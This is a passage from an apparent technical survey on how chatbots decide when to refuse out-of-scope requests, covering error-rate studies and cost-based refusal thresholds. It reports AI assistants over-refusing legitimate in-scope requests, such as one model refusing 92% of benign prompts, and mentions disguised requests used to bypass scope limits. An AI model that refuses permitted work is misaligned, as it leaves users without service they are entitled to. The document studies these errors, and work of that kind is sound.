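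These figures combine over-refusal, leakage and other mistakes, such as giving information before checking that the customer is entitled to it. They also come from deliberately difficult requests. When Liu and colleagues generated requests straight from the companies' rules, without aiming at likely points of failure, two test models made errors on about 4%, compared with 32% under the full method. But the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the true error rates on the difficult requests are probably higher than reported.

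Liu and colleagues found that 47.6% of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one rule, and that errors were about three times as frequent in those cases. They also sent 30 difficult requests to each of the public chatbots run by the American cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 responses incorrect. This shows that the problem exists outside simulations, but it isn't an estimate of how often residents get a bad answer.

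### Trained gates and unfamiliar topics

A developer who trains a gate has to choose examples of out-of-scope requests, and users will bring up topics those examples don't cover. Yunis and colleagues at IBM measured how much this matters. They tested the prompt, probe, fine-tuning and Circuit Breakers methods described earlier, as well as fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers. They also tested preference training, which teaches a model to prefer refusing out-of-scope requests and answering in-scope ones.

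In one experiment, researchers restricted a 7B Mistral model to six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and trained it to refuse mathematics and programming. In another, they swapped the permitted and refused tasks. They then tested both versions on general question answering and everyday requests such as recipes, which neither version's training had covered.

| Method | Language tasks: over-refusal | Language tasks: leakage on unfamiliar topics | Maths and programming: over-refusal | Maths and programming: leakage on unfamiliar topics |
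|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 58% | 16% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Preference training | 1% | 46% | 1% | 22% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 21% | 16% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 46% | 26% | 36% |
| Probe | 19% | 9% | 4% | 7% |

On the topics it had learned to refuse, the fine-tuned model answered only 5% of requests in the first experiment and 1% in the second, but on unfamiliar topics it answered 72% and 48%. A developer who tested it only on the topics it had learned to refuse would have thought it excellent. Circuit Breakers and the probe generalised better, but they also refused more in-scope requests in most cases. The rates varied a lot between topics, and Yunis and colleagues detected refusals by matching strings, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

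More varied training examples help models refuse out-of-scope tasks. In experiments by Yunis and colleagues, fine-tuning did worse than Circuit Breakers when the examples covered few kinds of out-of-scope task, but much better when they covered many. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, so a developer with limited time is probably better off collecting a few examples on each of many topics than thousands on one. These results come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

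Fine-tuning can also make leakage worse. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 (4B) on 2,000 questions from ten invented assistants, half in scope and half out. The model's leakage rate on plain exam questions rose from 40% to 97%. Choi and colleagues got better results when they trained on seven of their organisations and tested on the telecom company. Correct refusals of disguised requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss of performance on allowed requests. Their test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, which may explain some of the improvement.

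Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested their two classifiers on 17,201 synthetic pairs of system prompts and requests. The better one caught 99% of off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o with a prompt caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct.

These shares of correct refusals come from evenly split data. If 4% of requests were out of scope, as with the invented billing assistant, and the error rates stayed the same, about 80% of the better classifier's refusals would be correct, and only about 40% of GPT-4o's. The classifier that did better on synthetic pairs did worse on HarmBench, a public collection, where it caught 83% of the harmful requests and the other caught 99%.

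Some developers want to change an assistant's scope without retraining the underlying model. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that shifts the activations of models that read both images and text. They used 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope examples for each subject. According to human raters, four fairly old, small models with the add-on refused 80% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and 0% to 10.5% of in-scope ones. With only prompt instructions, the same models refused at most 29% of out-of-scope questions.

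Part of the add-on's training objective keeps its adjustments for in-scope and out-of-scope requests separate. When Yang and colleagues removed that part, one model still refused at least 93% of out-of-scope questions in every subject, but it now also refused 80% to 100% of in-scope questions. Someone measuring only the leakage rate would not have noticed that the assistant had stopped working.

### What each error costs

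Lei, Yunis and their colleagues measured how often assistants make errors. They did not measure how much an error harms a company, which depends heavily on what happens after the error.

When a billing assistant refuses a proper question, the customer may rephrase it, phone the company or give up. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a paper on a university policy assistant, describes "dead-end refusals" of valid questions that contain an out-of-scope term. The assistant searches for related in-scope material and offers reworded questions that the user can click. If this works, an over-refusal delays the user by a few seconds.

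Handing a customer over to staff costs the company more, but the customer still gets served. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that sends customers who show signs of vulnerability to a specialist phone team. It also blocks messages that aren't in English, so it could turn away a customer with a genuine problem and little English at the start. The cost of lost trust is harder to estimate than the cost of a phone call, because a customer who gives up on the assistant may never complain.

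Sometimes wasted computation is nearly the only harm a leak does. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, has a help desk assistant that screens out sales pitches, job applications and spam, partly to avoid wasting computation, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026). But screening also uses computation, because the gate has to check every request. With the invented figure of 4% out-of-scope requests, a gate can save computation overall only if checking a request takes less than 4% of the computation needed to answer one. The Singapore classifiers took about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest graphics processor, so they might meet that condition, though a second large language model probably wouldn't.

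Leakage can also embarrass the company that deploys the assistant. Yunis and colleagues cite a *Forbes* article from July 2024 about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, answering questions that had nothing to do with shopping. This leakage is mild, and a shop might reasonably tolerate it. Leakage can be much more serious in regulated work, as in Zhou's example of the clinical research platform.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The question was in scope because it concerned the airline's own fares, although people often cite the case as a warning about chatbots that stray from their purpose, and Lei and colleagues use it to show what a loss of control can lead to. A perfect scope gate would have let the question through, and the chatbot would have given the same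 wrong answer. In the invented billing example, this kind of error carries a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for a leak.

A company can estimate its costs with an experiment. For a few weeks, it could answer a random half of the harmless requests that its gate would normally refuse, and compare how many customers in each half phone within a day or two. The difference, multiplied by the cost of a call, gives part of what the refusals cost. Labelling the same requests shows how many of those refusals were mistakes. The computing cost of leaks is on the company's bill. Rare events such as lawsuits won't show up in a few weeks of data, so the company still has to guess their cost.

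### Why a single score can mislead

The harmonic mean in OffTopicEval treats over-refusal and leakage symmetrically, regardless of how many requests are in scope or which error is worse. An example compares two invented gates on the invented company's 10,000 requests, of which 400 are out of scope, with penalties of 4 for an over-refusal and 1 for a leak. It assumes that every in-scope answer is correct, so the penalty of 10 never applies.

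| Invented example | Over-refusal rate | Leakage rate | Harmonic mean | Over-refusals | Leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 10% | 10% | 90 | 960 | 40 | 3,880 |
| Gate B | 2% | 40% | 74 | 192 | 160 | 928 |
| No gate | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Gate A scores higher than Gate B but has more than four times the total penalty. Having no gate gives the lowest possible score and the lowest total penalty of the three options. With these invented penalties, a gate is worth having only if it refuses very few customers.

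The order changes if leaks are more serious. Gate B has a lower loss than no gate once the loss per leak exceeds 3.2, and Gate A has the lowest once it exceeds 25.6. Leaks might well be that serious for an assistant that could give out dangerous medical advice. The harmonic mean would be the same whatever the loss per leak.

OffTopicEval's results contain a similar reversal. Mistral Small scored 80.0 and Qwen-3 (235B) scored 77.8, but Mistral Small refused 27% of in-scope questions, compared with 1% for Qwen-3. Both answered less than 1% of undisguised out-of-scope requests. Mistral Small scored higher only because it did better on disguised requests, which count for half of the refusal rate in the score. For a company with few users who disguise their requests, Qwen-3 would be the better choice. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of harmonic mean to compare their methods, so their ranking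 has the same weakness.

A plain refusal rate is worse still, because a model can raise it by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) has an example from biology, where the refusals concern safety rather than scope. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the prompts overall and 92% of the benign ones, the latter in 60 trials with 12 prompts. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes separate rates for over-refusal, completed benign tasks and failures after an initial refusal. With separate rates like these, a company can weight each kind of error by how much it matters to the company and account for its own mix of requests.

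## Setting the threshold from costs

A company can calculate its threshold if it can say how bad each kind of error is. The method dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. Bad printing made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could either name such a character or reject it. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints this paper and the sequel that made the method famous.

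### Chow's reject rule

Chow assigned a cost to every outcome, worked out the expected cost of each decision the machine could make, and had it take the cheapest. Suppose the machine's best guess is right with probability $m$. A correct reading costs $W_c$, a rejection $W_r$ and an error $W_e$, in increasing order. Naming the character then costs $mW_c + (1-m)W_e$ on average, and rejecting it costs $W_r$. Rejection is cheaper when

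$$1-m > \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Chow gave this formula in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a correct reading costs nothing, the right-hand side is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The billing assistant's invented costs are 4 for refusing a customer and 10 for a wrong answer, so, for a request that is certainly in scope, it should refuse when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 0.4.

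The 1970 formula assumes that the machine uses the true probabilities, that all errors are equally bad, and that all rejections are equally bad. The 1957 version lets errors and rejections vary in how bad they are, because misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine. Deciding whether a request is in scope requires this more general version, because refusing is a mistake for an in-scope request and the right decision for any other.

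### The rule for scope

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is out of scope, $c_R$ the cost of refusing an in-scope request and $c_L$ the cost of answering an out-of-scope one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that every in-scope answer is right. Answering costs $p\,c_L$ on average, because it is a mistake only if the request is out of scope. Refusing costs $(1-p)\,c_R$. The assistant should therefore refuse when

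$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_R + c_L}.$$

With the invented costs of 4 and 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the two decisions cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule for any two-class decision in which the two errors have different costs.

The next figures are invented too. Suppose the gate sorts the 10,000 requests into five groups, and labellers then count the out-of-scope requests in each group.

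| Invented example | In scope | Out of scope | $p$ | Cost of answering all | Cost of refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 20 | 36,000 |
| Group 2 | 500 | 40 | 0.07 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Group 3 | 80 | 60 | 0.43 | 60 | 320 |
| Group 4 | 18 | 80 | 0.82 | 80 | 72 |
| Group 5 | 2 | 200 | 0.99 | 200 | 8 |

The assistant should refuse groups 4 and 5, which brings the total cost to 200, half of what it would be with no gate. The leakage rate is then 30%. Refusing group 3 as well would halve the leakage rate but raise the total cost to 460, which is worse than the 400 with no gate.

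### When the answer may be wrong

Now drop the assumption that in-scope answers are always right. Let $e$ be the probability that the model would answer this request wrongly if it is in scope, and $c_E$ the cost of such an answer. Answering now costs $p\,c_L + (1-p)\,e\,c_E$, while the cost of refusing is unchanged. Rearranging gives a rule for the odds that the request is out of scope: refuse when

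$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_R - c_E\,e}{c_L}.$$

With the invented costs of 4, 1 and 10, the threshold falls as the model becomes less reliable:

| Chance of a wrong answer, $e$ (invented) | Refuse when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

At $e = 0.4$, answering an in-scope request has an expected cost of 4, the same as refusing it, so refusing is at least as good whatever $p$ is. This value of $e$ is Chow's threshold again. The drop in the refusal threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 at $e = 0.1$ is fairly small, and a company whose model is usually right could reasonably ignore it. But a single threshold would be badly wrong for questions about old tariffs that the model often gets wrong.

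If the assistant refuses because $e$ is high, it can admit that it doesn't know. Customers probably find that less annoying than being told that a billing question is off-topic, so the company might give it a lower cost. If that cost were 2, for example, the assistant should say it doesn't know the answer to an in-scope question once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 0.2.

### Density ratios

Machine-learning researchers study almost the same decision, which they call "selective classification with out-of-distribution detection". A selective classifier abstains on inputs it would probably get wrong. An out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, comes from a different source than the training data.

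Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, treat the incoming stream as a mixture. A share $\pi$ comes from an outside source with density $p_O(x)$, and the rest comes from the familiar source with density $p_I(x)$. A density describes how often a source produces inputs like $x$. They prove that the cheapest classifier refuses when

$$r(x) + c_L\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} > c_R,$$

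where $r(x)$ is the expected loss from answering a familiar input, and $c_L$ is the extra cost of answering an outside input compared with refusing it. For the billing assistant, $r(x)$ is $c_E\,e$. By Bayes' rule, the share term times the density ratio equals $p/(1-p)$. Substituting both gives exactly the rule in the previous section.

The theorem assumes that the costs, the share and both densities are known, and that the classifier picks the best label from a finite list. A billing assistant writes free text instead, but this doesn't affect the decision to refuse, because the derivation above takes the model's answer as given, however good or bad, and compares its expected cost with that of refusing.

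Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reach a rule of the same form. They give weights that add up to 1 to three events: a wrong answer to a familiar input, with every wrong answer counting the same; the rejection of a familiar input ($c_{in}$); and the acceptance of an outside one ($c_{out}$). If an input can come from the familiar source at all, the best decision is to reject it when

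$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\,e + c_{out}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} > c_{in}.$$

The weights must reflect the share of out-of-scope requests as well as the costs. Setting $c_{out}$ to 0 gives Chow's rule, and setting the weight on wrong answers to 0 gives a threshold on the density ratio alone. With the invented costs and 4% of requests out of scope, Chow's rule has a threshold of 0.4 on the chance of error, and the threshold on the density ratio is 96.

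Narasimhan and colleagues prove that skipping the density ratio and refusing whenever the model has low confidence in its answer can go arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a classifier is trained only on requests about late fees and exit fees. A new request has a 10% chance of being about late fees, a 1% chance of being about exit fees and an 89% chance of being about neither. Because "neither" was not in its training data, the classifier divides its confidence between the two topics and gives late fees 10/11, or 91%. A chatbot has the same problem with "What is 2 plus 2?", which it can answer with near certainty whatever its scope.

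In a test on synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required a classifier to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. A score based only on the risk of error couldn't meet both requirements. With a score based only on the density ratio, the classifier made errors on 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted, compared with 13.3% with the best combination of the two scores.

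The density ratio still has to be estimated. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from familiar inputs alone without assumptions about the data. Intuitively, a file of billing questions contains no information about what else people will type. Their method adds an unlabelled mixture of familiar and outside inputs. A company with a live assistant could get this mixture by recording what users send, but the method is not much help before launch.

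### Correcting for rare out-of-scope requests

Developers often train a gate on equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope requests, as Chua and colleagues did. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio, also called the density ratio, is how many times more common such a request is among out-of-scope requests than among in-scope ones. Multiplying it by the share term gives the odds that the request is out of scope. If the assistant is always right about bills, it should refuse when these odds exceed 4. On balanced data the share term is 1, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 4. At the invented out-of-scope share of 4%, the term is 1/24, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 96.

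A company can correct a score without retraining the gate by converting the score to odds, dividing by 24 and converting the result back to a probability. A score of 0.8 from a gate calibrated on balanced data becomes odds of 4/24, or a probability of 14%. Refusing that request would have 24 times the expected cost of answering it. Or the company can leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 96/97, about 0.99.

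In the invented table, group 3 contains 15% of the out-of-scope requests and 0.83% of the in-scope ones, so its likelihood ratio is 18. A gate calibrated on balanced data would score these requests at 0.95. If the company applied the threshold of 0.8 without the correction, the assistant would refuse them, which is the mistake that made the gate worse than having no gate.

The same arithmetic can check whether a yes-or-no gate is worth having. The gate in the earlier invented example refuses 95% of out-of-scope requests and 3% of in-scope ones, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 32. That is well below the 96 needed to break even, and the gate costs 1,172 compared with 400 for no gate. To be worth having while still catching 95% of out-of-scope requests, it would have to refuse fewer than 1% of in-scope ones.

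This correction assumes that only the share has changed and that requests within each class look like those in the training data. The share also has to come from real traffic. If it were 2%, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 196, and at 8% it would have to exceed 46.

### Asking or handing over

Besides answering or refusing, the assistant could ask "Is this about your bill with us?" or pass the customer to a member of staff. *Learning with Rejection* mentions routing a caller to a customer representative as an example of abstaining that often costs less than an error.

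Suppose this third action costs 0.5 whatever the request turns out to be, and that in-scope answers are always right, as in the earlier case. Answering costs $p$ and refusing costs $4(1-p)$, so the assistant should answer when $p$ is below 0.5, refuse when it is above 0.875, and ask or hand over in between. The third action is useful only if it costs less than 0.8, because the better of the other two never costs more than that. In the table above, only group 4 falls in the middle range. Handing over its 98 requests costs 49, compared with 72 for refusing them, and reduces the total from 200 to 177.

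Rules with two cutoffs are common in classification. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that Chow's rule takes this form when there are two classes, rejecting items around the middle. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, describe a system that sends items between two cutoffs to a human expert, and their cost table allows the cost of review to depend on the item's true class. It probably does here, because an out-of-scope request, such as one for a cover letter, wastes some staff time. If a hand-off costs 0.5 for an in-scope request but 1 for an out-of-scope one, the same as a leak, it is never better than answering.

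Wrong answers make hand-offs more attractive. If a hand-off has a flat cost of 0.5 and the model has a 5% chance of answering wrongly, answering costs at least as much as handing off at every value of $p$. The company should then be willing to hand over even the plainest billing question, and the model would send almost everything to staff. A company that got this result should doubt its figure of 0.5, because the cost per hand-off may be higher with 9,000 customers than with 98. A clarifying question wouldn't help with these requests, because it can establish whether the customer means their bill but not whether the model will give the right tariff.

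### Telling the model what errors cost

When the model itself is the gate, the company might write the costs into the system prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes something similar for tests of language models. The instructions state a confidence target $t$, and the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above $t$. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to Chow's set-up with a rejection cost of $1-t$ and an error cost of 1. The invented costs of 4 and 10 correspond to a target of 0.6, so a wrong answer loses 1.5 points.

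Models have not followed such targets closely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a target of 10%, which would be right only if its chance of answering correctly was below 10% on nearly half the items. The same paper cites evidence that an instruction to abstain changes behaviour more than the size of the penalty does. Models also have thresholds of their own, which no deploying company chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was given no threshold and was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of 38.6%.

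Training may eventually fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that earlier methods that penalise errors by a fixed amount build in a single level of risk tolerance, and presents a method that trains a model to adapt to the confidence target in its prompt. All of this work concerns wrong answers rather than scope, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a company that can get a score is probably better off applying the threshold outside the model. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does this for an agent that queries clinical databases. A separate layer produces a calibrated estimate of the chance that the agent is right, then applies Chow's rule to decide whether to deliver the answer.

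### The argument and its premises

The case for a cost-based threshold rests on four premises:

1. The company can put the costs of the possible outcomes on one scale.
2. The company can tell, for each request, whether the probability that it is out of scope is above or below the threshold.
3. The costs add up, so the cost of one decision doesn't depend on the others.
4. The company wants the lowest expected total cost.

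If all four hold, the company should refuse a request exactly when refusing has the lower expected cost, because choosing the lower expected cost for every request gives the lowest total.

The second premise is weaker than it may seem because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues stress, a decision rule needs only the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, $p$ values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors that cross the threshold do matter, and Fumera and colleagues found in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Experiments are needed to determine whether a gate can estimate $p$ well enough.

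The third premise is false in some ordinary cases. A customer is probably angrier at a third refusal than at the first. One leak can also make later ones more likely, as Lei and colleagues found when they continued conversations after a successful bypass. The rule could account for such effects by raising the costs partway through a conversation, but that takes more data than most companies have.

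The fourth premise suits a company that makes thousands of small decisions, where the total will be close to its expected value. It is less convincing if one rare leak could close the business.

### Objections to the costs

Most objections concern the first premise. Franc and colleagues (2023) say that costs are difficult to set because they often come in different units. For a billing assistant, this would mean comparing the annoyance of customers it wrongly refuses with the embarrassment caused by screenshots of answers it should have refused to give. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) says that the costs of errors are usually unknown.

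Any threshold a company picks implies a judgement about how bad an over-refusal is relative to a leak, even if the company never discussed it. If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two are equally bad. A threshold of 0.7 implies that an over-refusal is 2.3 times as bad as a leak, and 0.95 implies that it is 19 times as bad. The scope rule needs only this ratio, so the company doesn't have to estimate the harm from embarrassment in pounds.

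A rough range is often enough. Suppose the invented company can agree only that an over-refusal is between 2 and 8 times as bad as a leak. The threshold then lies between 0.67 and 0.89, and only group 4 in the table has a treatment that depends on the exact figure. The wrong choice for that group would do at most as much harm as 64 leaks. The company could narrow the range with a live experiment like the one described earlier, or decide that the difference is too small to argue over.

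Costs also vary between requests, which an average can hide. If 99 in 100 leaks are harmless and cost nothing, while the last costs 100, the average is 1, as in the invented example, but a threshold of 0.8 is wrong for both kinds. A gate that could distinguish them should answer all the harmless requests and refuse a potentially serious one whenever $p$ exceeds 4/104, or about 0.04. Chow's 1957 method allows for this because it accepts a separate cost for every type of error. This is difficult in practice because the gate has to recognise the serious kind, and such a low threshold will also refuse customers whose billing questions resemble it.

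A harder objection is that the costs fall on different people. The customer suffers most of the harm from an over-refusal, and the company most of the harm from a harmless leak. Suppose the company bears 1 of the invented over-refusal cost of 4 and the customer bears 3. A company that counts only its own losses would set the threshold at 0.5. It would then refuse requests with a $p$ between 0.5 and 0.8, even though its customers would lose more than it saved.

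Counting the customers' losses in full corrects the threshold but doesn't prevent over-refusals from falling mostly on one group. The expected total loss is the same whether over-refusals are spread across all customers or concentrated on people who write in unusual English. Guan and colleagues found such concentration when they tested a method that limits the overall share of items a classifier declines to classify. On data about abalones, with a limit of 30%, the method declined 73% of the rarer class. Their alternative, which gives each class its own limit, declined 28% of that class. A company could likewise limit the over-refusal rate separately for each group of customers it can identify, and use costs to set the threshold within those limits.

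### Capping leaks instead of pricing them

Some leaks may be too serious to trade against convenience. If a regulator forbids an assistant from giving investment advice, the bank can't justify a breach by pointing to the customers it kept happy. The company might then want a cap, such as "answer at most 1% of these requests", and the fewest over-refusals possible within it:

$$\text{minimise the over-refusal rate, subject to leakage rate} \le \alpha.$$

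This is the Neyman-Pearson formulation. The solution is to refuse the requests with the highest likelihood ratios first and continue until the leakage rate falls to $\alpha$. Narasimhan and colleagues instead cap the rate at which the gate wrongly rejects familiar inputs. Franc and colleagues (2023) cap both rates and minimise the average loss on the familiar inputs that the classifier accepts. Their best rule again thresholds a weighted sum of the risk of error and the density ratio.

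Neither version requires knowing the costs of refusals and leaks or the share of requests that are out of scope. Franc and colleagues (2024) count not needing the share as an advantage, because it is unknown and often changes. However, a cap on the leak rate doesn't limit the number of leaks. If out-of-scope traffic triples, so does the number of leaks that a 1% cap allows.

A leakage cap also implies a minimum cost per leak. In the invented table, a cap of 15% forces the assistant to refuse group 3, which turns away 80 more customers to stop 60 leaks. At a cost of 4 per customer turned away, this is worthwhile only if a leak costs at least 5.3. A cap of 5% forces the assistant to refuse group 2 as well. It then turns away 600 customers in total, and the implied cost of a leak is at least 50. A company should work out this cost before it adopts a cap, because a cap that sounds modest may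 turn away more customers than the company would accept.

Sometimes no threshold reaches the cap exactly. To reach 20% in this example, the assistant would have to refuse two thirds of group 3 at random, which is why the theorems with caps allow random decisions. Two customers with the same question could then get different treatment. With finely graded scores, few requests score exactly at the threshold, so the problem mostly disappears.

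A company can combine error costs with caps on error rates. The billing company could set a low cap for requests that try to obtain another customer's data, where it has a legal duty, and use the costs of 4 and 1 for poems and homework. This requires a separate score for the serious category and enough labelled examples to check that its leakage rate is below the cap. The gate may not be able to meet every limit. In the invented example, no threshold keeps the leakage rate below 5% and the over-refusal rate below 1%, so a company that requires both needs a better gate.

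## The trade-off between risk and coverage

A gate that refuses more requests usually lets through fewer mistakes. The size of the reduction depends on how well the gate's score separates good answers from bad ones, and a *risk-coverage curve* shows this for every threshold. The curve plots *selective risk*, the average loss among the requests the assistant answers, against coverage, the share of requests it answers. In this section, the loss is 1 if the assistant answers an out-of-scope request or gets an in-scope one wrong, and 0 if it answers an in-scope request correctly. Refusals don't count towards selective risk, even when they turn away customers.

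### A curve from ten requests

The following requests and scores are invented. Two of the ten requests are out of scope, a much higher share than the billing assistant's 4%, because at that rate a table this small would contain none. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just above that row's score, so that the assistant answers that request and every request listed above it.

| Refusal score | Request | Loss if answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
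|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | "When is my bill due?" | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.03 | "Can I pay by direct debit?" | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.05 | "Is there an exit fee on my old 2019 tariff?" | 1 (wrong answer) | 30% | 33% |
| 0.08 | "Why did I get a late fee?" | 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.10 | "What is this router charge?" | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.15 | "Has my refund gone through?" | 0 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.30 | "Translate this bill into Polish" | 0 | 70% | 14% |
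| 0.55 | "Is your rival's tariff cheaper?" | 1 (out of scope) | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | "What is 2% of £38.50?", after a late-fee question | 0 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.95 | "Write a cover letter for a bakery job" | 1 (out of scope) | 100% | 30% |

From left to right, the curve stays at zero for the first two requests, jumps to 33% at the tariff question, falls to 14% as the assistant adds correct answers, and ends at 30% when it answers everything. Refusing more requests can therefore raise the risk. At 50% coverage, the assistant answers fewer requests than at 70% and has a higher selective risk, so the company has no reason to choose 50%. The only sensible choices on this curve are 20%, 70%, 90% and 100%.

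El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of the two are achievable. They mostly studied problems where at least one of the rules the learner considers labels every input correctly. A learner can then guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the rules that fit its training data agree. If the number of rules is finite, the share of inputs it must refuse falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. But even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, they found a case where a learner must refuse every input to guarantee zero errors.

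Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to already trained image classifiers. Given a risk target, their method searches for a threshold that meets it with high probability. They preferred a target to penalties because it is hard to say how large the penalty should be when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. One network misclassified about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. With a 1% target, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it classified 96%.

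### How it differs from a ROC curve

A *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of out-of-scope requests that a gate refuses (1 minus the leakage rate) against the share of in-scope requests that it refuses (the over-refusal rate). With a threshold just above 0.30, the gate in the table refuses the two out-of-scope requests and one of the eight in-scope ones, so its leakage rate is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 12.5%.

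Suppose each of the two out-of-scope requests now arrives twice. The ROC curve stays the same, because the two error rates don't depend on the mix of requests. But the selective risk of answering everything rises from 30% to 42%, or 5 in 12.

The ROC curve for scope also does not measure whether answers are correct. The area under it is the chance that a random out-of-scope request scores higher than a random in-scope one, here 15 in 16, or 94%. That is excellent for a scope gate, but it would be just as high if the model got every billing question wrong.

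A company can calculate one curve from the other if it knows its traffic. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are out of scope, $L$ the leakage rate, $R$ the over-refusal rate and $e$ the share of answered in-scope requests that the model gets wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \pi L + (1-\pi)(1-R), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-R)\,e}{\text{coverage}}.$$

The company can therefore measure $L$ and $R$ on a test file split evenly between in-scope and out-of-scope requests, then insert its real share of out-of-scope requests. A risk-coverage curve drawn from that file alone would describe a company where half of the requests are out of scope.

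### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which is to compute the selective risk after each request, as in the table, and average the results. The area for the ten requests is 0.187. A perfect ordering, with the seven right answers first, would give 0.065.

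The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) therefore compares the areas of different scores only on the same model and dataset. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts the area of the perfect ordering, which leaves 0.122 here. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), this difference still depends on accuracy.

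Traub and colleagues also object that the area gives too much weight to mistakes the gate was confident about. The tariff question accounts for about three quarters of the 0.187 because its loss enters the average when there are few other answers. They propose dividing the total loss by all requests instead of only the answered ones, so that a mistake's weight falls steadily with its position. This change altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

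Neither kind of area is enough to choose a threshold. Suppose a second gate ranks six of the right answers first, then the three bad ones, then the last right answer. Its area is 0.103, much better than the first gate's 0.187. But at 90% coverage its selective risk is 33%, compared with 22% for the first gate, so a company that has to answer at least 90% of requests should choose the first gate despite its worse area. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets the area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random. A company wouldn't pick its coverage that way. It needs one point on the curve, and the threshold with the lowest cost is one such point.

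### The fewest refusals a target allows

A company may prefer to set a target for selective risk, such as 5%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows how to calculate the smallest share of requests the company would have to refuse. The calculation needs only the target and the average loss with no gate.

Let $m$ be the average loss if the assistant answers everything, $a$ the target and $r$ the share of requests it refuses. Every loss is between 0 and 1. The answered requests are a share $1-r$ of the total and have an average loss of at most $a$, so they contribute at most $a(1-r)$ to $m$. The refused requests contribute at most $r$, because none has a loss above 1. Therefore

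$$m \le a(1-r) + r, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r \ge \frac{m-a}{1-a}.$$

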